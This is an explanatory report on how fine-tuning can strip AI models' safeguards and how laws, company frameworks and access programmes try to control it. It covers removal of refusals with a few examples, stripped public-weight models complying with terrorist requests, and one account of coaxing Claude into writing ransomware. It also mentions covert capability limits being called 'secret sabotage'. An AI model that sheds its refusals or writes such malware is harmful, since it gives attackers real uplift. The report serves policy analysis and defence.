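The result is 1 if the directions are identical and −1 if they are opposite. SEAM pushes it towards −1, so that training the model to give harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker would then end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but does so incompetently.

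Without an attack, TAR reduced the share of harmful answers on one set of requests from 13% to 5%, and SEAM reduced it to 2%, but the protected models were generally worse at following ordinary instructions. When Kuo and colleagues re-tested these defences with simple attacks they were not designed to resist, the share of harmful answers rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

A protected model still has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead remove the relevant text from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. This was more than ten times the resistance of the existing defences they compared, and the researchers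 saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so an attacker could make up for some of the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search tool. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for a model with a trillion parameters.

OpenAI's weaker version of this approach did not have a clear effect. The company filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether this had helped, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities but without the same reduction in biology data, and compared it with gpt-oss. The two models did about equally well in biology. Halving the text on a subject probably leaves a model enough to learn it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues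 tried to remove all the dangerous material.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialised texts on pathogens with little effect on most customers, but removing everything useful for insurance fraud would also remove what the insurer's assistant needs to know about claims.

### The pilot on terrorist misuse

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorist use of technology, published a pilot test that included two models already stripped of their safeguards. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them with public weights, and graded nearly 2,500 answers.

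The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. Each request was a single text question with no follow-up. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some stated a harmless one, and some stated no purpose. The graders looked for uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get from a web search.

About a third of the answers gave such help. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. Keyword matching would probably count many of those answers as safe.

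The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Other people had made them from models with public weights and put them on mainstream download sites, where anyone could find them. Falcon3, one of the safest models in the pilot, also has public weights, but its good result applies to the version its developer published and doesn't show how a stripped copy would behave.

Two models are too few to show how copies stripped of their safeguards behave in general. The pilot produced an average of about 92 answers per model, so a rate of 89% has a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points either way. A high compliance rate also doesn't show that the answers were correct, and removing a model's safeguards can make it less competent. The pilot left out long conversations and software tools, both of which might make a model more helpful to a terrorist.

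Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing their models' safeguards before release and publish the results. It wrote that it knew of no major release where the developer had done this. That seems to overlook OpenAI, which had reported nearly a year earlier that it could reduce gpt-oss's refusals almost to zero. OpenAI released the weights because it judged the model not capable enough to cause severe harm even without refusals.

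### Licences, gated downloads and hosting sites

A developer can attach conditions to the weights it publishes. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, with a usage policy. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes that licence as fairly generous but not open source. Franzen expected Mistral Large 4 to have a custom licence too.

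Licences work best on organisations that have something to lose. The insurer has lawyers and a reputation, so it would probably obey a clause banning certain uses. An anonymous attacker could ignore the clause, and the developer might never find out. Even a known user can be hard to stop. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used its models for Chinese military purposes.

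With a gated download, users have to accept the terms before they get the files, and the developer may also ask who they are or approve each request. Partnership on AI suggested that developers consider making users accept a licence first. Gating gives the developer a record of who downloaded the weights and may discourage casual misuse, but an approved user can pass a copy to people who never went through the gate.

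Hosting sites can act on altered copies of a model after its release. Partnership on AI proposed that these sites set and enforce clear rules for the models they host, for example against models tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent. A site can remove a model that advertises its lack of safeguards, but the two models in the terrorism pilot whose safeguards had been removed show that such copies were still easy to find in July 2026.

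Companies that supply computing power offer one more opportunity to control the largest models. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so most users will have to rent computing power or pay a company to run the model. Tech Against Terrorism proposes that companies that run models for others check customers who use stripped versions on a large scale. These checks would do little about smaller models, which people can run at home. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b, for example, to work on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

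## What do laws and company safety frameworks require?

In the EU and California, a business that fine-tunes a model for ordinary use almost never takes on the original developer's legal duties. The developer keeps those duties, but it must test for severe risks only if the model is among the largest. For many smaller models, the EU's rules on models don't require anyone to test how fine-tuning has affected the safeguards.

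### Models and systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for the systems companies build from them. In the insurer's case, the model is GPT-4.1 mini or its fine-tuned version, and the system is the finished claims assistant, including its website, instructions and filters.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as an addition) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The provider must document the model, give information about it to companies that build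 on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Commission can also add smaller models to this class. Providers must evaluate models in this class, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission doesn't accept a model's safeguards as a reason to take it out of the class.

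| Who | Position under the AI Act | What it must test |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer of a smaller general-purpose model | Model provider | No set safety tests, but it must document those it has done, unless the model is free and open-source |
| Original developer of a model with systemic risk | Model provider with extra duties | Severe risks, throughout the model's life |
| Business whose fine-tuning takes up to a third of the original computing | Normally not a model provider | Nothing under the model rules |
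| Business whose fine-tuning takes more than a third | Provider of the modified model | Severe risks, if the original model had systemic risk |
| Business that turns a system to a high-risk purpose | Provider of a high-risk system | Whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, from December 2027 at the earliest |

### The one-third rule

The Act does not define when a business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. In July 2025 the European Commission said this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute (number of operations) used to train the original model.

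A common estimate for language models is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes all its weights on 10 million tokens:

original training = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

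one third = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

fine-tuning = 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The fine-tuning job is 500,000 times too small to make the customer a provider. Because the model has the same number of parameters in both training runs, the customer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the developer used. If each of the insurer's 1,800 letters and its reply together came to 1,000 tokens, the insurer would have to train on the whole file about 2.8 million times.

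Customers often can't do this calculation because the developer hasn't published how much compute it used to train the original model. If a customer can't estimate that figure either, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

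The 70-billion-parameter model is below the systemic-risk level, so the lower threshold would apply. This threshold is 63 times lower than the one based on the model's real compute, but the customer's job would still be about 8,000 times too small to reach it.

The rule appears not to have changed since 2025. The European Commission's help desk for the Act still gave the same figures in April 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, covers the guidelines and mentions no new threshold for modifications.

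A business that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified one did too. The business would then have to notify the Commission and take on the full duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

### Is compute the right measure?

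The European Commission set the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute partly because compute is fairly easy to estimate, and it allows a 30% margin of error in the estimate. A proportion also treats small and large models alike, because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model so much that the original provider could not have foreseen the new risks. It admits that few modifications reach that level today and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

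The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. That is a good argument in the insurer's case. If every customer became a provider, hundreds of businesses would have to file documents about a few thousand letters or product descriptions, and regulators would learn little from them.

However, compute is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning it for five passes over ten examples. If each example had 100 tokens, the same training on the 70-billion-parameter model would use a billionth of the threshold compute. Even training it on the 300 million tokens of biological-threat material that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would fall short of the threshold by a factor of about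 17,000. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and a model can lose its refusals without becoming more general or capable.

Regulators could treat the one-third compute threshold as a guide and not a limit. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) takes the guidelines to mean that regulators will judge a "significant change" case by case. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also calls the one-third figure a rule of thumb and says the real test is whether there is a significant change. On that reading, a business that removed the safeguards from a very capable model could become its provider however little compute it used, because it had changed the systemic risk.

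That argument has two problems. First, the Commission's FAQ is firmer than its guidelines, saying that businesses become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold. Second, the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. If the Commission doesn't treat safeguards as removing that risk when it classifies a model, stripping them out may not legally add any. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

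The gap is widest for models like the one in the example, whose original training used less than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer has no duty to test it for severe risks unless the Commission adds it to the systemic-risk class, and the businesses that fine-tune it have no such duty either.

If the developer releases the weights under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to document its own tests for the authorities. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying. The developer may still verify users' identities before they download the model and ban uses that would seriously endanger the public. The exemption doesn't cover licences that require separate permission above a certain number of users.

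### Who modifies the model in a hosted job?

The one-third rule applies to a business that modifies another company's model. If the weights have been released, that business is clearly whoever runs the training. It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model on a hosted platform, because both the customer and the platform take part. The European Commission decides such cases individually. In a footnote, it says that control over the weights may be an important factor and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example.

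That footnote could matter more to the insurer than the threshold does. The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI counts as the modifier when it runs the insurer's job on GPT-4.1 mini, the fine-tuned version is still OpenAI's model, and any continuing duties OpenAI has for the original should extend to it. If the insurer counts as the modifier, the job falls far below the threshold, so the fine-tuned version has no provider of its own.

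Microsoft's service is harder to classify because Microsoft holds the weights of the fine-tuned model, but OpenAI developed the original and the customer chose the data. The footnote points towards Microsoft, but a fine-tuning job of that size would not make Microsoft a provider under the one-third rule unless Microsoft was acting on OpenAI's behalf.

### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet their duties for models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply in some other way.

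Signatories write a safety framework and carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They identify the severe risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the model again.

After release, they monitor the model and run lighter tests at trigger points, which they choose and must justify. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training or a change in what users can do with the model. Opening a fine-tuning service would be a sensible trigger point, since it lets customers change the behaviour that the developer tested.

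Signatories must also review their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have good reason to think it is no longer adequate. The Code gives the example of a safeguard that has become, or is likely to become, much less effective. Strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning removes a model's refusals could therefore require a signatory to review its framework early, although a single customer's fine-tuning job would not.

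According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the Code also requires signatories testing for dangerous capabilities to draw out what the model can do at least as well as likely misusers could. The appendix lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. A developer that released weights after testing only the published version would have trouble meeting that standard. The appendix comes close to requiring the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, but only for models with systemic risk.

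The Code's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning can undo, and opening access in phases. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* describes how a developer can start with registered API users and widen access if monitoring goes well.

Monitoring a model is much harder once its weights are public. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code therefore encourages developers of such models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that will use the models.

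### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers cover providers, so they would not normally apply to an insurer that fine-tunes a model.

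The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the model rules, used its new powers three weeks later. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. An insurer could complain there if it could not get the information it needed about the original model.

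Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The European Commission treats later versions built on the same pre-training as the same model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so most customers' fine-tuned versions of it will probably have been shut down before the rules fully apply to the original.

### When the purpose makes a system high-risk

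The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems depend on what a business uses the system for, regardless of the amount of training. The strictest rules apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, border control and critical infrastructure. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its claims assistant on old job applications and uses it to rank candidates for its claims team. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance treats a tool as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for choosing between candidates. The insurer would then need a risk management system, checks on its training data, logs and human oversight, and would have to show that the tool met these requirements before using it. The same model could draft replies to claimants without meeting these requirements,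 although the insurer must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

A business that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system may have to repeat the assessment. Retraining the recruitment tool could count, but the Commission has not finished explaining which changes do. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on such modifications and on how companies in the supply chain should divide their responsibilities.

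The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An insurer that launched its recruitment tool in 2026 might therefore bring it under the rules by retraining it in 2028.

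### State laws and federal powers in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 16 times the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

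The law counts all training together, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting the training into stages. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply. The EU's one-third rule covers only changes made by another company, so it would not apply in this case.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers earning less than $500 million have a lighter reporting duty.

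These duties are meant for companies that train frontier models, so an insurer is unlikely to take them on by fine-tuning one. The law also addresses catastrophic risk, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as including 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An insurer's usual problems, such as an assistant that has begun helping customers with false claims, would fall well short of that.

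An older California law could affect the insurer more directly. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, developers must publish documentation about their training data before they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. If a fine-tuned assistant for policyholders counts as a substantial modification, the insurer might have to describe the letters it used for fine-tuning. This documentation would not show whether the assistant still refused harmful requests.

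New York's RAISE Act took a different approach to responsibility, at least in the version debated in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If someone else fine-tuned the model before it caused harm, that wording raises the question of whether the developer should have expected the change. The evidence that refusals are easy to remove would make it harder for the developer to say it could not have known.

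Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal rules specific to models with released weights in July 2025. The government can still use other powers. The Future of Life Institute reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. Such an order works on a hosted model because the company can switch off access, but it would not recover weights that people had already downloaded.

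### China's rules

China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI cover models whether their weights are private or released. Özcan and colleagues describe the rules as mainly concerned with controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights. The rules put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. A developer could therefore work hard to make its original model's answers acceptable to the authorities without measuring how dangerous the model became after fine-tuning.

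### Company safety frameworks

Large developers also have their own safety frameworks for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Its reviewers were still dissatisfied with how the companies would make decisions under these frameworks. The table covers the four companies with the highest grades.

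| Company | What the institute gave credit for | What it wants changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fairly detailed framework with a commitment to outside audits | Replace descriptive risk limits with numerical ones |
| OpenAI | Broad risk assessment and strong outside testing | Stop leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | New coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company | Make clear who can halt a release, and add independent audits |
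| Meta | More detail on how it identifies risks and possible attackers | Set measurable limits and arrange audits of the framework |

A company's safety framework matters most for fine-tuning when the company decides whether to let others train a model. OpenAI faced this decision with gpt-oss and measured the model against the "High" level in its policy. If leaders can overrule the safety group, even a clear test result may not stop a release.

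Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model comes close to a danger limit, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is most serious for released weights, because a later pause would not undo the release.

Company safety frameworks also leave a gap in hosted fine-tuning. Tests of the original model can't show whether a customer's later training has made it more capable in a dangerous field, and the checks OpenAI and Microsoft run before releasing a fine-tuned model have no category for such increases in capability.

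The institute urged Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are among the companies that give users the most freedom, because they let anyone download their leading models. Mistral reportedly committed in 2025 to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. European regulators may therefore have seen a Mistral framework that businesses fine-tuning its models have not seen.

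## How strict should control over fine-tuning be, compared with ordinary use?

Fine-tuning probably needs stricter control than ordinary use, because a customer who trains a model can remove refusals that an ordinary customer can only try to get around. People disagree about how much stricter. Some would treat hosted fine-tuning like a release of the weights, while others would leave most decisions to the customer. Two intermediate proposals are to test the model only before it goes into service and to give more freedom to customers the provider has vetted.

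The motor insurer is an easy case because few people would object to an assistant that discusses whiplash. A hospital group that wants a model to talk frankly about drug overdoses is a harder case. Its emergency doctors need to know which drug combinations are most dangerous and how soon a patient needs an antidote, but someone planning a suicide or a poisoning could ask the same questions.

### Treating hosted fine-tuning like released weights

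If ten examples can remove a model's safeguards, a provider should judge its fine-tuning service by what the model can do without those safeguards. Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that fine-tuning services bring the risks of private models much closer to those of models with released weights. OpenAI had said that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high-risk as long as the provider banned risky uses and took reasonable precautions. That defence is weaker if the provider also sells fine-tuning that can undo those precautions. Stanford HAI advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models and less on whether the weights are public.

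Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting released weights does not fix the underlying weakness, because that weakness exists wherever a company offers fine-tuning. Gomes would put controls in the hardware, for example by using chips that can keep a verifiable record of training runs.

Equal treatment would require a provider to run a worst-case fine-tuning test before opening its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. If the model were too dangerous without its refusals, nobody outside the company could fine-tune it.

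But a hosting provider can read the training file, filter the answers and close the account, and it would lose these powers if it released the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same comparison and reports that people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the safety margin for released weights has to be set differently because release removes most controls on deployment.

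A provider's power to close accounts and inspect training data helps more against some harms than others. Closing an account can stop a fraud campaign that needs thousands of messages, but it does little about dangerous instructions that someone needs to read only once. Inspecting the training data is also of limited use, because screening misses so much. The case for controlling fine-tuning as strictly as publishing the weights is therefore most convincing for biological weapons and similar dangers, where one good answer might matter. For fraud or harassment, a provider that monitors its customers can reasonably allow more than it would if it were publishing the weights.

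### Testing before the model goes into service

Training a model doesn't hurt anyone until somebody uses the model. A provider could therefore let customers train freely in a closed setting and save its strictest test for the finished model. OpenAI and Microsoft come close to this, although both also screen the training data.

The finished model is also easier to judge than the training file. A tester can run it with the customer's instructions and filters, and can see whether frank training data has made it dangerous or just frank. The hospital would benefit, because a general screen for self-harm might reject its file before anyone could test the resulting model. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) similarly recommends that businesses that adapt models add filters and keep running evaluations suited to their own use.

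A safety check that applies only before launch can miss misuse, because the person who trains the model may be its only user. Someone who wants instructions for a poison could get them in one private conversation without launching a product. The check therefore has to come before any use, including private trials.

That creates a problem for honest customers such as the hospital, which has to read some answers to check whether its training worked. The provider could run the hospital's test questions itself and return only scores, or show a limited number of answers with its filters on and keep a record of them.

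Unlimited training also gives an attacker more chances. If a gate wrongly passed 20% of dangerous models and each attempt were independent, five attempts would give a 67% chance of getting at least one model through. A provider that allows unlimited training should therefore review customers who repeatedly fail the gate.

### Giving verified customers more freedom

Under graded access, a customer's freedom to fine-tune depends on who it is, what it wants to do and which model it wants to train. Özcan and colleagues propose graded access for released weights, with openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists hosted fine-tuning, monitored API access and vetting of people who work on defence as possible stages on the way to a full release. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

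A provider could start by letting any customer train a small or old model, since it matters less if a less capable model stops refusing harmful requests. It could require identity checks for its newer models, and add specialist tests and human review for fields such as biology. The main advantage of this approach is that the provider can give a hospital the access it needs without giving everyone the same access.

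Companies already do something like this for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often make identical requests. These programmes control how people use a model and don't let them train it, but they show what grading involves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026:

| Level | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
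| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Applicants verify their identity or business and describe their work. Organisations must also confirm they have certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in the programme to check for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products whose users can prompt the model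 directly.

OpenAI has two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and what each allows depends on the model. An approved Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but needs Red to get fewer from Astra. Individuals must have a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check.

Some of the people these programmes are meant to help find them frustrating. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to find security problems in a product they were working on. Claude found one, and then safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting several business days for approval, handing over a passport or identity card, and losing any exemption from data retention, and instead used GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with released weights, through a European host. Anthropic's target for Defense Access is two days, which is shorter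 than the wait the engineer described, and some data-retention exemptions do survive. But two days is still a long time during an attack.

Approval systems can also fail. SC Media reported in April 2026 that Claude had not recognised some users' approved exemptions when they connected through the API. OpenAI removed some Blue users after finding a fault in its verification process, and told them that reapplying would not guarantee their return. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

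The opposite failure, in which a model does something its provider still forbids, is more worrying. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes joining Anthropic's programme within days, on terms that still ruled out ransomware, and then getting Claude to write some. One person's test doesn't show how often this happens, but it does mean a provider can't assume its remaining limits hold once it has relaxed the others.

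Strict control also gives developers power over who can use a model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to a restricted model. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. Some of its entry requirements also favour established firms. For example, a small testing company without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers.

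Identity checks also cannot show how fine-tuning changed a model. A reputable hospital can weaken a model's safeguards by accident as easily as anyone else. A provider that gives customers different levels of access would still have to test each fine-tuned model, though identity checks would help it choose appropriate tests.

### Leaving the decision to customers

Mistral defended this position after the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it said that businesses can decide how to fine-tune its models and add the safety controls they need for their setting. It also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

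There is a strong case for relying on customers' knowledge. A toxicologist knows better than an AI company which overdose questions a hospital model should answer. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same point about people who do specialised work, and adds that public weights let outsiders inspect and revise a developer's choices. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models slow security teams in an emergency and that organisations should have AI they control.

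Mistral's concern about concentrated power also has some support. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic backed away from covert limits on the model's capabilities in June 2026 after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A company can't secretly change a model that customers have already downloaded. For many countries, dependence on foreign companies is the bigger worry. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a small model with released weights may be the only one that a public hospital can adapt and run locally. Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, argues that openness can give people more agency over AI.

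Customers who fine-tune a model may know their own field without knowing how the training has changed the model's behaviour outside it. A toxicologist might check hundreds of answers about overdoses without discovering that the model now helps with malware. The people harmed may also have had no part in the decision to fine-tune it.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) raises a different objection. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but few do, because the long training that teaches the skill also teaches professional ethics. A model that anyone can download supplies the knowledge without that training. This is a good reason to care who uses the hospital's model, although medical textbooks also supply knowledge without the training.

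Thinking Machines Lab rejects indiscriminate release. Before publishing the weights of its Inkling models, it tested them internally, fine-tuned them to study their worst-case capabilities, and had four outside organisations test Inkling. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing models with public weights. This approach to openness is more cautious than the one in Mistral's statement, which leaves the choice of controls to the business.

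### Researchers who need to alter models

Researchers also want access to fine-tuning because they can't measure its effects on a model without it. Most of the detailed evidence on how fine-tuning makes models stop refusing harmful requests comes from models with released weights. If companies closed their fine-tuning services to everyone, outsiders would know even less about the most capable models.

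Companies could give researchers this access without publishing the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels:

- **AL1:** evaluators send prompts and read answers, with little information about the model. This might suit a minor update.
- **AL2:** they also get limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about it. This might suit a model with much greater capabilities than the last one.
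- **AL3:** they get full access to the internal workings, including custom fine-tuning, and comprehensive information. This might suit a step change in capability, or a case where the decision to launch depends on the results.

More access should make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability that the model's refusals conceal, and more time to repeat their tests should make them less likely to overestimate one. Evaluators often have little time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

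Letting evaluators fine-tune a model and study its classifiers also creates risks. They learn things that would help an attacker if leaked, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse the model directly. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator does, and confidentiality agreements. Evaluators could fine-tune the model through an API without holding its weights.

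This proposal weakens the claim that research requires released weights, but only for researchers the company accepts. It is meant for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A doctoral student studying how a model's refusals fail in Thai, or a critic the company dislikes, might still need weights they can download.

### Not offering fine-tuning at all

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping its weights private and refusing to let customers train the model, as OpenAI will largely do once its self-serve platform closes. Every customer then uses weights that the developer has tested, and many businesses have less need for fine-tuning now that prompting has improved. The hospital might get suitable answers without training by describing its staff and its policy in the model's instructions.

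Customers who still need fine-tuning can use models with released weights instead, and these are improving. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading models with released weights were only four to seven months behind those of the best private models. If that gap holds, refusing to fine-tune a private model delays a determined attacker by months and leaves honest customers without the provider's checks.

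Some professionals have already moved from hosted models to ones they run themselves. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), the security company Crowdfense looks for software flaws with models on its own computers, partly to keep its findings confidential. Privacy would give a hospital the same reason to leave a provider, even if the provider's rules were lenient.

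Gomes predicts that restricting fine-tuning without offering a supervised alternative will push people towards tools that nobody can audit. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people work around bans, but it covered AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many customers would move to an unsupervised model if they could no longer fine-tune a supervised one.

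### The hospital's model

Each position would ask something different of the hospital group:

| Position | What the hospital would have to do | What might wrongly stop it | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment with released weights | Choose a model that is acceptable even without refusals | A ban on training the most capable models, whoever the customer is | Bad overdose advice, which tests for catastrophic risks don't cover |
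| Control at deployment | Train freely, then pass a strict test before any use | A self-harm test that ignores the clinical setting | Lost refusals in areas or languages outside the test |
| Graded access | Verify itself, name its users, accept monitoring and pass a medical test | Slow approval, or an unchanged general test | A verified employee with bad intentions |
| Openness | Download, train, test and secure a model itself | Nothing | Damage that the hospital doesn't notice and no provider can repair |
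| No fine-tuning | Rely on instructions and adjustable filters | The original model's refusals | Staff turning to tools the hospital doesn't control |

Existing checks could block the hospital at several points. Data screening might flag case notes about overdoses. OpenAI's self-harm and illicit categories, Microsoft's self-harm test and a simple count of refusals might all count correct clinical answers as failures. Anthropic's programme for cyber work wouldn't help even if the hospital used the original model without fine-tuning it, because the programme leaves safeguards in other fields unchanged.

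Suppose a gate sends a model 100 requests about self-harm and allows it to comply with at most 10%. Twenty of the requests ask about dangerous doses without giving a reason. The hospital's model answers 15 of those and refuses everything else, so it fails with a harmful compliance rate of 15%. Its answers might be dangerous on a public website but useful in an emergency department, and the gate can't account for the setting.

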